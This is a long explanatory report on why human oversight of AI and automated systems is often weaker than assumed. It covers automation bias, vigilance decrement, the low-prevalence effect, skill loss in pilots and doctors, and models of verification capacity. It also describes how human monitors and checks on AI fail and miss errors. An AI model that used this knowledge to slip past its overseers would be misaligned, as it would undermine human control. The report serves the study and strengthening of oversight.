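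Second readers were more sceptical of the AI than of colleagues. Their odds of correcting a wrong first reading were about twice as high if it came from the AI, but most of this advantage came from dismissing the AI's false alarms. Across AI and human first readers together, the first reading missed a cancer 52 times, and the second reader also missed it in 32 of those cases. That is a conditional miss rate of 62 per cent and a risk reduction factor of 1.6, close to the factor for very experienced radiologists in the mammography study.

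The radiologists who acted as first readers missed about 16 per cent of cancers when working alone. The gap between 16 and 62 per cent cannot all be automation bias, because a cancer that one reader overlooks is often hard to see. The cause hardly matters for the safety calculation, though, because a hospital that used 16 per cent as its checker's miss rate would still claim a risk reduction factor of about 6 when the actual factor was less than 2.

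On balance, the newer studies find a smaller average effect than Dratsch and colleagues did, particularly among experts and when people form their own view first. They don't show that the effect has disappeared, and they don't support a factor of 10. Wrong advice still strongly swayed inexperienced readers. The most encouraging results concern false alarms, but a safety barrier usually has to catch misses.

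### When the AI omits a finding

A radiologist can examine a false mark on a scan, but has nothing to examine when the AI omits a hazard. An AI can omit a hazard even when it is capable of reporting it. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave language models 64 written radiology cases. Each contained a lung nodule and a separate danger, such as a collapsed lung under pressure or free air below the diaphragm. When asked to report all significant findings, four models mentioned the danger almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they mentioned it in 8 to 53 per cent of cases, depending on the model. When asked to report only the nodule, none of them ever mentioned it.

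In the last result, the model only followed its instructions, but "give me a detailed work-up of the nodule" is an ordinary request, and a doctor might well expect the answer to mention a collapsed lung. Shin compares this with inattentional blindness in people, who can overlook something obvious while concentrating on something else. In one well-known experiment, researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla into a chest scan, and 83 per cent of the radiologists searching the scan for nodules failed to report the gorilla.

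Shin's cases came from templates, other language models judged the answers, and one leading model in the wider set of seven was largely unaffected. The paper is therefore stronger evidence that such omissions happen than of how often they would happen in a hospital. Conventional detection software has a similar gap by design, because a program built to find nodules cannot report anything else.

Shin describes the risk as two attention gates in series, the model's and the overseer's. Suppose 100 scans contain a second danger and the model omits it from 52 reports, the rate for one of the four models. A doctor who reads every scan in full and misses 3 per cent of dangers would overlook one or two of the 52. If the model's omissions affected the doctor as much as the aid's failure to alert them affected Skitka's students, the doctor would overlook about 21. No one has run this trial with doctors,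 so the figure of 21 is only an illustration.

The two gates may also fail together. If a hospital asks both the software and the doctor whether there is a nodule, that shared question can cause both to miss other problems. Shin cites a study in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked whether the patient had a melanoma. In the tank example, a network trained to read the level will not report a leaking flange in the same picture, and an operator whose only duty is to confirm the level may not notice it either.

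One remedy is to add a second check that isn't limited to the narrow question. In 24 of Shin's scenarios, a second AI process with an open-ended instruction recovered every omitted finding. Similarly, a person could be required to inspect the whole picture, with time set aside for it. The aneurysm study suggests that people won't do this unprompted. Many readers in the study assumed that the maker had tuned the software to miss very little, and they worried little about what it might have missed.

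### What makes the effect larger or smaller

Workload matters because checking competes with the person's other tasks. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency mainly where people had several tasks, as a lone control room operator with six tanks does. Software that saves time may also lead the owner to assign more work. Kim and colleagues found that reading a scan took 136 seconds with the AI and 179 without it, and a manager could easily use the 43 seconds saved for extra scans rather than extra checking.

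Experience reduces automation bias, but inconsistently. Very experienced radiologists were not swayed by false aneurysm marks, but those reading wrongly labelled mammograms still got more than half of them wrong. An assessor therefore cannot assume that a senior person is free of the bias.

A good record encourages reliance. Dratsch and colleagues used ten correct suggestions to build trust, and Kim and colleagues showed their readers five correct detections for the same reason. Months of correct readings on a real tank would presumably have a stronger effect, and people also detect errors less well when they are rare. But people can over-rely on a system without overrating it. The aid in Skitka's study was right 94 per cent of the time, and the students who followed its wrong instructions estimated its accuracy at about 82 per cent.

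The evidence on accountability is mixed. In the experiment by Mosier and colleagues, making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. In Skitka's study, students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). Feeling responsible seems to matter more than being formally held responsible, but the feeling is harder for an owner to create or measure.

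Accountability can also make people more likely to accept the machine's advice. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel obliged to follow up a positive AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. If a tank's owner requires the operator to write a report after every rejected reading but never after a confirmed one, agreeing with the machine becomes safer for the operator.

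### Training people about the bias

Training is the cheapest remedy and an obvious response to the EU AI Act, under which overseers are meant to be aware of automation bias. Skitka tested training on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. One group was told that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and a second that they must. A third also learned about commission and omission errors and how to avoid them.

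| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | Implied risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| Told that they could check | 3.84 | 1.6 |
| Told that they must check | 3.31 | 1.8 |
| Taught about the bias | 2.59 | 2.3 |

Teaching people about the bias reduced commission errors. Ordering them to check had no statistically significant effect, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction. Adding a second crew member also made no difference, though the co-pilots had a set of multiplication problems to solve as well. None of the measures reduced omission errors.

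This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's claim that training does not prevent the bias, if "prevent" means "eliminate". The trained students still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions within an hour or so of the lesson, when its effect was probably strongest. Warnings about a particular system may not work much better. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for sonographers, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

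Medical Xpress (2023) reported that Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reaches its results, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The mammography study did not test these measures. Explanations can backfire. Tan cites an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept AI recommendations, whether or not they were correct.

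Training is still worth doing, because it costs little and cut errors from 3.84 to 2.59. But in this experiment it raised the factor only from 1.6 to 2.3, so an owner who needs a factor of 10 can't base the safety claim on a training record.

### Relying on the AI can be rational

Calling this behaviour a bias may be unfair. If a system is usually better than the person, following it should lead to fewer mistakes overall, and in Skitka's first experiment it did. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. Those with the aid got about 11 more right on the 88 events where it worked and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed.

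In the tank example, suppose the network is wrong on 1 per cent of transfers, the operator's glance at the picture is wrong on 10 per cent, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the network is right 11 times as often as the operator (0.99 × 0.10 against 0.01 × 0.90), so an operator who wants to be right as often as possible should follow the network every time.

Whether to defer to the AI depends partly on how bad each mistake would be. Stopping the pump for a few minutes to read the float gauge is a nuisance, while an overflow can kill people. If an overflow is more than 11 times as bad as a needless stop, the operator should stop the pump whenever the picture looks wrong, even though the odds are against an overflow. Deference is therefore rational only for someone who considers the two mistakes about equally bad or has no easy way to check.

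Even if it were entirely rational for the operator to defer to the network, the operator's check would get no safety credit. An operator who always sides with the network stops none of its errors, so the check has a risk reduction factor of 1. The owner may be right that tank readings are more accurate than before, but that accuracy comes from the network, which nobody could certify.

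## Vigilance: why people miss rare errors

An operator who distrusts the network and wants to catch its errors can still miss them, because people are bad at watching for something that almost never happens. Military researchers began measuring this weakness during the Second World War.

### Mackworth's clock

British aircrews searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by watching radar screens on long flights. They were trained and motivated, but the longer they watched, the more echoes they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In two-hour sessions, he had people watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and report the rare times it jumped two steps at once.

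*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15, so replacing the operator every half hour would come too late to prevent most of the loss. These figures are group averages, and individuals rarely follow them closely, as Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*.

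The historical review *The vigilance decrement* (2025) reports that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

Mackworth's clock is a poor model for some human checks because the double jump was over in a moment, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* stresses this difference. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over a watch when the signal stays in view, and Hemmerich and colleagues cite a mammography study that found no loss of sensitivity over time. An operator who confirms a reading that stays on the screen is in a similar position to the radiologist, but a driver who supervises an automated car is closer to Mackworth's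 observers because the chance to react soon passes.

### Depletion or underload

One explanation for the vigilance decrement is that watching is hard work and drains a limited supply of attention that people cannot refill while the task continues. The other is that watching is so monotonous that the mind drifts to something else.

The two accounts differ on what happens when the task gets harder. If attention runs out, the decline should be steeper on a harder task, and several experiments have found this. In work cited by *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination*, accuracy fell faster when people had to hold locations in memory as they watched. Sleep deprivation also worsens the decline. According to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*, people also find these tasks tiring and stressful,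 which early underload theories could not explain.

If boredom is the cause, a more demanding task should help, and other experiments have also found that it does. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which people did worse on an easy task than on two tasks at once, did better when the task was more varied, and reported more off-task thoughts as time went on. Mackworth's telephone call also seems to support the underload explanation, since a call interrupts the boredom but is hardly a rest.

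Both accounts are probably right, but for different tasks. In one experiment, performance declined under low and high mental load but held steady under moderate load, though a later attempt failed to replicate this. A third theory holds that people's supply of attention stays constant, but they gradually lose control over where it goes. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* tested this theory, and Hemmerich and colleagues describe the support for it as initial.

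If operators miss errors because of depletion, the tank owner may need shorter watches and fewer tanks per operator. If the cause is underload, the owner may need to give each operator more to do. A more accurate network makes underload more likely because it leaves the operator with less to correct.

### Sensitivity and criterion

In signal detection theory, an operator can miss an error because of low sensitivity or a high decision criterion. Wrong readings usually look more suspicious to the operator than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' average levels of suspicion, measured in standard deviations. The decision criterion is the level of suspicion at which the operator stops the pump. Stopping for a wrong reading is a hit, and stopping for a correct one is a false alarm.

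An operator with a stricter criterion has fewer false alarms and more misses, even if they can tell right from wrong as well as before. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the criterion that produces the fewest mistakes overall is:

criterion = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

Here p is the share of readings that are wrong, and the criterion is the distance above the average correct reading. With d′ at 3, an illustrative value, the results are:

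| Share of readings that are wrong | Wrong readings missed | Correct readings stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 22% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 51% | 0.1% |

The operator's eyesight, knowledge and effort are the same in every row. When only 1 reading in 100 is wrong, most readings that look slightly odd are correct, so an operator who wants to be right needs stronger evidence before stopping the pump.

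The formula treats a missed error and a needless stop as equally bad, but on a petrol tank a missed error is worse. If it is 99 times as bad, the best criterion when 1 per cent of readings are wrong is the same as in the first row, and the operator misses only 7 per cent of errors. But in 10,000 readings that operator would stop the pump for 93 wrong readings and about 660 correct ones. Seven out of eight stops would be needless, and few sites would tolerate that for long.

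Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether sensitivity or the criterion changes during a long watch. That year, Broadbent and Gregory found that the criterion became stricter, while Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. *The vigilance decrement* follows the dispute through later reviews. In 1977 Swets concluded that the change in criterion often explained the whole decline, and that sensitivity fell by about 20 per cent in the experiments where it fell. In 1995 See and colleagues analysed 138 experimental conditions and found some loss of sensitivity in most of them.

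The review also raises a third possibility, that people sometimes stop paying attention altogether. Someone who is daydreaming produces neither hits nor false alarms, which looks in the data like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. An owner may be able to relax a strict criterion by rewarding caution, but that does little for an operator who isn't looking.

### What rarity does without a long watch

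Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested the effect of rarity with a simulated baggage-screening task. People missed 7 per cent of targets when targets appeared in half the images, and 30 per cent when targets appeared in 1 per cent of them, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. If the searcher were a safety barrier, the risk reduction factor would have dropped from about 14 to 3.3.

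People appear to miss rare targets mainly because they adopt a stricter criterion, meaning they need more evidence before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion became stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, showed no reliable change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

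Expertise offers little protection against missing rare targets. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in radiologists and airport screeners. Cancers in screening mammography are far rarer than the targets in most experiments, at three or four per 1,000 women.

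Feedback after every decision makes the shift larger, presumably because people are told repeatedly that nothing was there. Mackworth found that feedback helped, but he measured decline over a session, whereas Caruso and colleagues compared rare targets with common ones. A tank operator who learns after each delivery that the network was right again gets the kind of feedback that makes the shift larger.

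Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Sixty people searched for a letter T among Ls, with a target in either 10 or 50 per cent of displays. After one in four displays, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the search. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and on displays that contained a target, the rare-target group reported more wandering. Once the analysis took wandering into account, rarity explained little more.

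This supports the underload account, but the researchers don't claim that mind wandering explains everything. They gave no feedback, to keep people from linking their errors to their wandering. That was sensible, but feedback strengthens the criterion shift, so the experiment probably understates the criterion's role when people do get feedback.

Most remedies have not worked well. Wolfe's group tried seven, including slowing people's responses and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and that they also increased false alarms. Planting artificial errors among the real ones applies the same idea to a human check.

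Shorter shifts address the vigilance decrement but not the low-prevalence effect, because even an operator who has just started a shift knows that the network is nearly always right.

### A better model and a weaker check

Suppose a new version of the network reduces wrong readings from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, and the operators' miss rate rises from 10 to 30 per cent because errors are now rare. These figures are illustrative:

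| | Old network | New network |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong readings in 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share the operators miss | 10% | 30% |
| Errors that get through | 100 | 30 |
| Operators' risk reduction factor | 10 | 3.3 |

The network has improved by a factor of 10, but the network and operators together have improved by a factor of only 3.3. An owner who tested the operators with the old network and kept claiming that they reduce errors by a factor of 10 would expect 10 errors to get through, but 30 would. The owner therefore needs to measure the credit for a human check again whenever the model's error rate changes much.

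A threefold rise in misses is plausible but may be somewhat high. The formula above gives a 2.3-fold rise when prevalence falls from 10 to 1 per cent. Wolfe and colleagues found a fourfold rise, but over a much wider range, from 50 to 1 per cent, and most of the effect may already be present at 10 per cent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates of 40 per cent or more in some experiments where prevalence was 10 per cent or lower.

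Reducing the network's error rate makes the network and its operators no safer together if the operators' miss rate rises by the same factor. For example, if the network makes half as many errors but the operators miss twice the share of them, the same number get through. The miss rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so operators who start by missing 10 per cent of errors can cancel at most a tenfold improvement in the network, while those who start at 1 per cent can cancel a hundredfold improvement.

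Radpour's table of joint failure rates keeps the researcher's accuracy at 80 per cent while the AI's rises from 60 to 70 per cent, so the joint failure rate falls from 8 to 6 per cent. But if the better AI made the researcher slightly less watchful, so that they missed 27 per cent of hazards instead of 20, the joint rate would stay at about 8 per cent, even with Radpour's assumption of independence. Radpour rightly lists the vigilance decrement as a reason to give people an AI assistant, but checking the assistant is also a vigilance task.

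Two other changes can cancel the benefit of a better network. The owner may use it for more work, and with four times as many transfers, the 30 errors in the table become 120, more than before the improvement. The remaining errors may also be harder to see if the developers fixed the obvious ones first, which would reduce the operators' sensitivity as well as shifting their criterion.

### When the machine is steadily reliable

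Good automation also lowers a person's guard in ways other than making errors rare. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people fly a simple simulator, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions the routine missed. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every 10 minutes for others.

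After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very well, whether or not the routine was constant. Both results fit Parasuraman and Manzey's later account, in which complacency arises from competing tasks. They also suggest that an operator with one tank and nothing else to do might check a steady network well, at least for as long as a laboratory session.

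### Supervised driving

Millions of drivers now do a similar job. Tesla's Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver has to watch the road and correct its mistakes. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* describes how drivers whose vigilance has declined tend to disengage and turn to other activities. Ladkin, citing news reports, notes that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration was reviewing 23 Tesla crashes by March 2021.

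NHTSA closed its main Autopilot investigation in April 2024, after reviewing 956 crashes. It concluded that Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak given how freely they could use Autopilot, and that foreseeable misuse had played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes. In 59 crashes, the hazard was visible for five seconds or more before impact, so an attentive driver would often have had time to react.

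These findings show that a legal duty to supervise, with reminders, did not keep every driver watching. They don't give a miss rate, because crash reports leave out the occasions when a driver noticed the problem and braked. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the driver warnings through a software update. NHTSA then opened a further inquiry into whether the update was adequate, partly because updated cars had also crashed.

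Later investigations concern Tesla's more capable software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which also handles city streets. NHTSA opened one in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian, and another in October 2025 over traffic violations such as running red lights. Opening an investigation does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect. Drivers must still catch the software's errors, and the evidence on prevalence suggests that they will miss a larger share of those errors if they become rarer.

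Driver monitoring is the usual remedy. Some systems sense a hand on the steering wheel, others track the driver's head or eyes with a camera, and they warn the driver when attention seems to lapse. In 2018 Victor and colleagues published test-track experiments in which people supervised a highly reliable automated car that eventually failed to avoid an obstacle. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) crashed into an obstacle they were looking at, although the researchers had told them about the system's limits. As a barrier against that failure, the drivers had a risk reduction factor of about 3.6.

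These results come from a test track and may not hold on public roads. Monitoring is still worth having, because drivers who look away would probably do worse, but the experiments support only the claim that it keeps people looking in the right direction. Similarly, a camera in the tank's control room could confirm that the operator had looked at the float gauge, but not that they had noticed its reading differed from the network's.

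## How automation erodes the skill needed to override it

An operator who notices that the float gauge and the network disagree still has to work out which is right, and may then have to finish the transfer without the network. Both tasks take skill, and people lose skills they don't use. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic account of why automation causes this loss.

### Bainbridge's argument

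Bainbridge wrote about process plants and aircraft, where automatic systems had taken over routine control and people stood by for abnormal conditions. The argument has four steps:

1. Designers automate because they consider operators unreliable and inefficient. But designers also make mistakes, which can be a major source of operating problems.
2. Operators keep whatever tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. These can be an arbitrary collection, with little thought given to supporting them.
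3. The automation takes over the routine work, through which operators used to practise the skills that their remaining tasks require.
4. Operators also have to monitor the automation, although the owner installed it because it does the job better than they do.

Automation erodes manual skill first. Experienced operators can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while beginners overshoot and correct. After years of only watching the automation, an experienced operator may be a beginner again. They will probably have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job requires more skill than usual.

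Operators also lose knowledge. To diagnose an unfamiliar fault, they need to understand how the plant behaves, and people develop that understanding by applying it and seeing the results. They also need to know what the plant is doing now. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. The tank operator has only 20 minutes for the whole response, including working out the plant's current state.

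The fourth step concerns monitoring. Bainbridge argues that even a vigilant operator cannot check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly, because it weighs more factors, faster, than a person can. Operators can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the owner installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, operators have no sound basis for that either, so Bainbridge calls the task impossible. That conclusion is too strong for the tank, where an operator can check the network's answer with a dipstick without following its calculation. It is more convincing where no independent measurement exists, as with a forecast.

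Bainbridge argued that people lose practice even when a system only advises them and they still make every decision. People who follow advice respond more slowly than people who work out the actions themselves, and they get no practice in thinking the problem through. A tank operator may have confirmed 200 readings without ever judging a level unaided.

Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument and contains little data, but researchers have since tested several of its claims.

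### Losing track of the current state

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied how people perform when they have to take over work from a machine. An expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human experts) helped participants with a navigation task and then failed. Participants with poorer situation awareness, or grasp of what was going on, took longer to make decisions after the failure.

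The amount of control people had while the system was working strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause was a shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it. Loss of skill cannot easily explain an effect that appears within a single experiment, so practice alone would not remove it. For example, a tank operator who judges levels well may still need several minutes to work out how long the pump has been running and how much petrol is still to come.

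*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports a later experiment in which 30 people shared a control task with a computer in different ways. They recovered less well from a failure if the computer had been carrying out the actions. This favours advisory systems, in which the operator works the valve, over systems in which the network works it and the operator can override. But an operator can still turn a valve on the network's advice without thinking about the level.

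### What airline pilots forget

Pilots are the best-studied supervisors of automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator, with and without the usual automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft.

The pilots' hand-eye skills were mostly intact. With the autopilot off, and even without the display that tells them which way to steer, they generally kept to their course, though they missed some speeds and altitudes. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised flying with all these aids off.

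The pilots did much worse at navigation. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and works out the next step, and asked the pilots to navigate with older radio equipment. Nearly all could still operate the equipment, but many lost track of where they were or what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the approach if they could not land, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made none of the recorded errors.

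The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings that would normally identify the fault. The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong, but did less well at working out what it was and avoiding the consequences:

| Simulated fault | Said something was wrong | Diagnosed the fault | Suffered the consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 100% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
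| Heading indicator was off | 94% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

When the altimeter failed, three-quarters of these pilots strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude, although a working altimeter was available elsewhere in the cockpit. They would still look like an excellent barrier if noticing a fault counted as success. A test of a tank operator could be misleading in the same way if it ended when the operator said "that looks odd".

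Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following what the automation is doing lose the skills it replaces. That is plausible, but people whose minds wander might also make more errors for other reasons. The study did not test the same pilots earlier or compare them with a group that had flown without automation, so the evidence that their skills declined relies partly on their own reports that they had once learned those skills well.

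*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) is less reassuring about hand-eye skills. In the study, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer flights, performed worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or time since flight school did.

The two results are compatible because Casner and colleagues counted large deviations, such as a course indicator reaching the end of its scale, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how precisely pilots followed the ideal path. Hand-flying may therefore become less precise well before it becomes unsafe. For a human check on AI, losing cognitive skill matters more than losing manual skill, because an operator who has forgotten how to judge a reading will not know that a valve needs closing.

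### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. BEA, the French air accident investigator, published its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* in 2012. According to the passages quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds temporarily disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections.

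The captain had already left the cockpit, so two co-pilots had to take over. The BEA lists "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path" among the causes. The aircraft went into a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift, and never recovered.

The crew had to take control suddenly, when they could not rely on their speed readings. Bainbridge described this situation, in which people take over because something is wrong and so need more skill than usual. Unlike a tank operator, who has to discover a wrong reading, the crew did not have to discover for themselves that the automation had stopped flying the aircraft.

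*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) cites the crash as a sign of inadequate manual flying skills. We cannot separate lost skill from surprise or missing information using one accident, but the pilots Casner and colleagues tested had similar trouble without being in danger. When all their airspeed readings were wrong, 15 of the 16 followed them until the stall warning went off. Most then lowered the nose, but only five increased thrust, and half went on to set off the warning at least four times.

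### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The most direct evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Software can highlight suspicious areas on the live video. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software, before and after several centres introduced it. Gan and Gan (2026) report in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that the share of these procedures in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

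These figures give only a rough limit on the miss rate, because nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma. Suppose the same share of patients had one in both periods. Even if the doctors had missed none of those patients before, they would have missed 21 per cent of them afterwards, giving them a risk reduction factor of at most 4.7 as an unaided check.

The study was observational, so it cannot establish that the doctors lost skill. Gan and Gan mention that changes in effort, in the mix of patients or in other conditions could also explain the result. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, the doctors may have been as skilled as before. If doctors who were used to prompts had begun to search less carefully, the human check would still be weaker, but a refresher course in recognising adenomas might not help much.

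In September 2026, Gan and Gan called this the closest available observation of unaided detection after routine use of an aid. They proposed a study that could separate the explanations. Teams would receive a checking tool in random order and regularly take tests without it, and some teams, also chosen at random, would get extra training. If unaided detection fell in the teams with the tool but held steady in those with the extra training, loss of skill would be the likely cause.

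### A model of verification capacity

Gan and Gan also model how an organisation can lose the ability to check work even while making sensible decisions. They define verification capacity as people's skill at detecting a specified error without their usual automated checker. For the tank, the checker might be software that compares the network's readings with the volume delivered and warns the operator of any discrepancy. Verification capacity would then be what the operator can still catch when that software is down.

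It measures the ability to detect errors by sensitivity, d′. If the sources of evidence are independent, their contributions add up:

d′² = baseline evidence + human skill + automated checker

The baseline is what people could detect without specific training. Skill changes over time:

skill next period = share of skill that survives × skill now + gains from practice and training

An organisation loses skill when staff stop using it or trained staff leave, and regains it through practice, training and hiring experienced people. The organisation chooses how much to spend on practice and training, and tries to minimise the sum of this spending and the harm from missed errors. When the automated checker improves, extra human skill prevents fewer errors while the checker is working, so the organisation has less reason to pay for it.

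Gan and Gan give a numerical example in which 15 per cent of skill disappears each period and people wrongly reject 5 per cent of correct work. The checker works for a long time and then fails:

| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
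| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

When the strong checker fails, the risk reduction factor drops from about 140 to 1.3. The staff then miss 78.5 per cent of errors, while people with no specific training would miss 87.4 per cent.

The organisation in this example foresees the loss of skill and bears the full consequences of every missed error. Over a long period that includes checker failures, it misses 8.8 per cent of errors with the strong checker and 15.0 per cent with the weak one, so the strong checker is better on average. During those failures, however, the organisation misses 41.3 per cent of errors with the strong checker and 23.0 per cent with the weak one.

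The average miss rate is a reasonable guide if errors arrive at a steady rate, but it can mislead if the same event, such as a software update, both disables the checker and causes errors. An owner who claims credit for the operator as a backup to the checker also needs the miss rate for when the checker is down, because that is when the backup has to work.

Retraining people after the failure may be too slow. Suppose staff need a skill level of 1, lose 10 per cent of their skill each period, and gain nothing from new training until four periods after the checker fails. Staff who start at 1 will have fallen to 0.73 before the training helps. To avoid falling below 1, staff need to start at about 1.37. They can start lower if practice during the failure itself restores skill, or if help arrives sooner.

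All these numbers are illustrative, not estimates by Gan and Gan from a real workplace. The model assumes that people know the checker has failed, and it leaves out automation bias, so a silent failure could be worse. On the other hand, it assumes that a better tool makes human skill less useful. Some tools need expert interpretation, and improving those need not reduce the incentive to train people. The model gives good reason to measure how well people check without their tools, but it cannot predict how much skill a particular group will have lost.

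### Losing a skill and never having it

All 16 pilots in Casner and colleagues' study had learned to fly by hand before they came to rely on automation, and they reported considerable training in hand-flying and in the older method of navigation. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring findings on hand-eye skills depend on this training and may not hold if future pilots get less of it.

Bainbridge raised the same concern in 1983. The automated plants of the time relied on the skills of the former manual operators who monitored them, and later generations could not be expected to have those skills. Classroom teaching would not provide them, because without practical exercises people understand and remember little of what they learn about a process.

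One of the tank's operators may have spent ten years judging levels with a dipstick and float gauge before the network arrived, while a new colleague has always had the network. If both miss the same wrong reading, the experienced operator needs a refresher, but the new one needs initial training, which may mean working without the network until they can do the job unaided.

The difference also affects how long test results remain valid. Most operators tested in the network's first year will have learned the job without it. Ten years later, staff numbers, procedures and annual drills could all be the same, but few of the operators would ever have learned to judge a level themselves. A refresher schedule based on the first group would then be far too light.

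AI may also affect how people learn skills in the first place. Gan and Gan cite a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which AI assistance affected how well people learned a programming library, and the effect depended on how they used the AI. This suggests that people can still learn with some kinds of assistance, but the experiment did not measure whether they could later check an AI's work.

### Unaided practice and drills

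The obvious reply is to have people do the work without the AI often enough to keep up their skill. Armed forces face a similar problem because, as MITRE's *The Doing* (2021) notes in a review of skill retention, soldiers must stay prepared for tasks that they may never perform for real. Some regulators set minimum amounts of practice, which Gan and Gan summarise:

- A licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Operators also take an annual operating test and practise specified abnormal events every year.
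- A US airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days.

These rules do not guarantee that people practise the skill that automation replaces. A pilot can use the autopilot for most of a flight, and a reactor operator can spend seven shifts watching a plant that runs normally. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to include manual flying in normal operations. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually. EASA also recommends balancing the use of automation with maintaining manual skills, but its advice is not binding.

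There is little evidence on how much practice people need. In a 1971 study that Casner and colleagues describe, newly trained pilots stopped flying for four months. Their hand-eye skills held up well, but their cognitive skills, including memory for procedures, deteriorated significantly. This suggests that an annual drill is too infrequent to maintain diagnostic skill, although experienced operators may forget more slowly than recent trainees.

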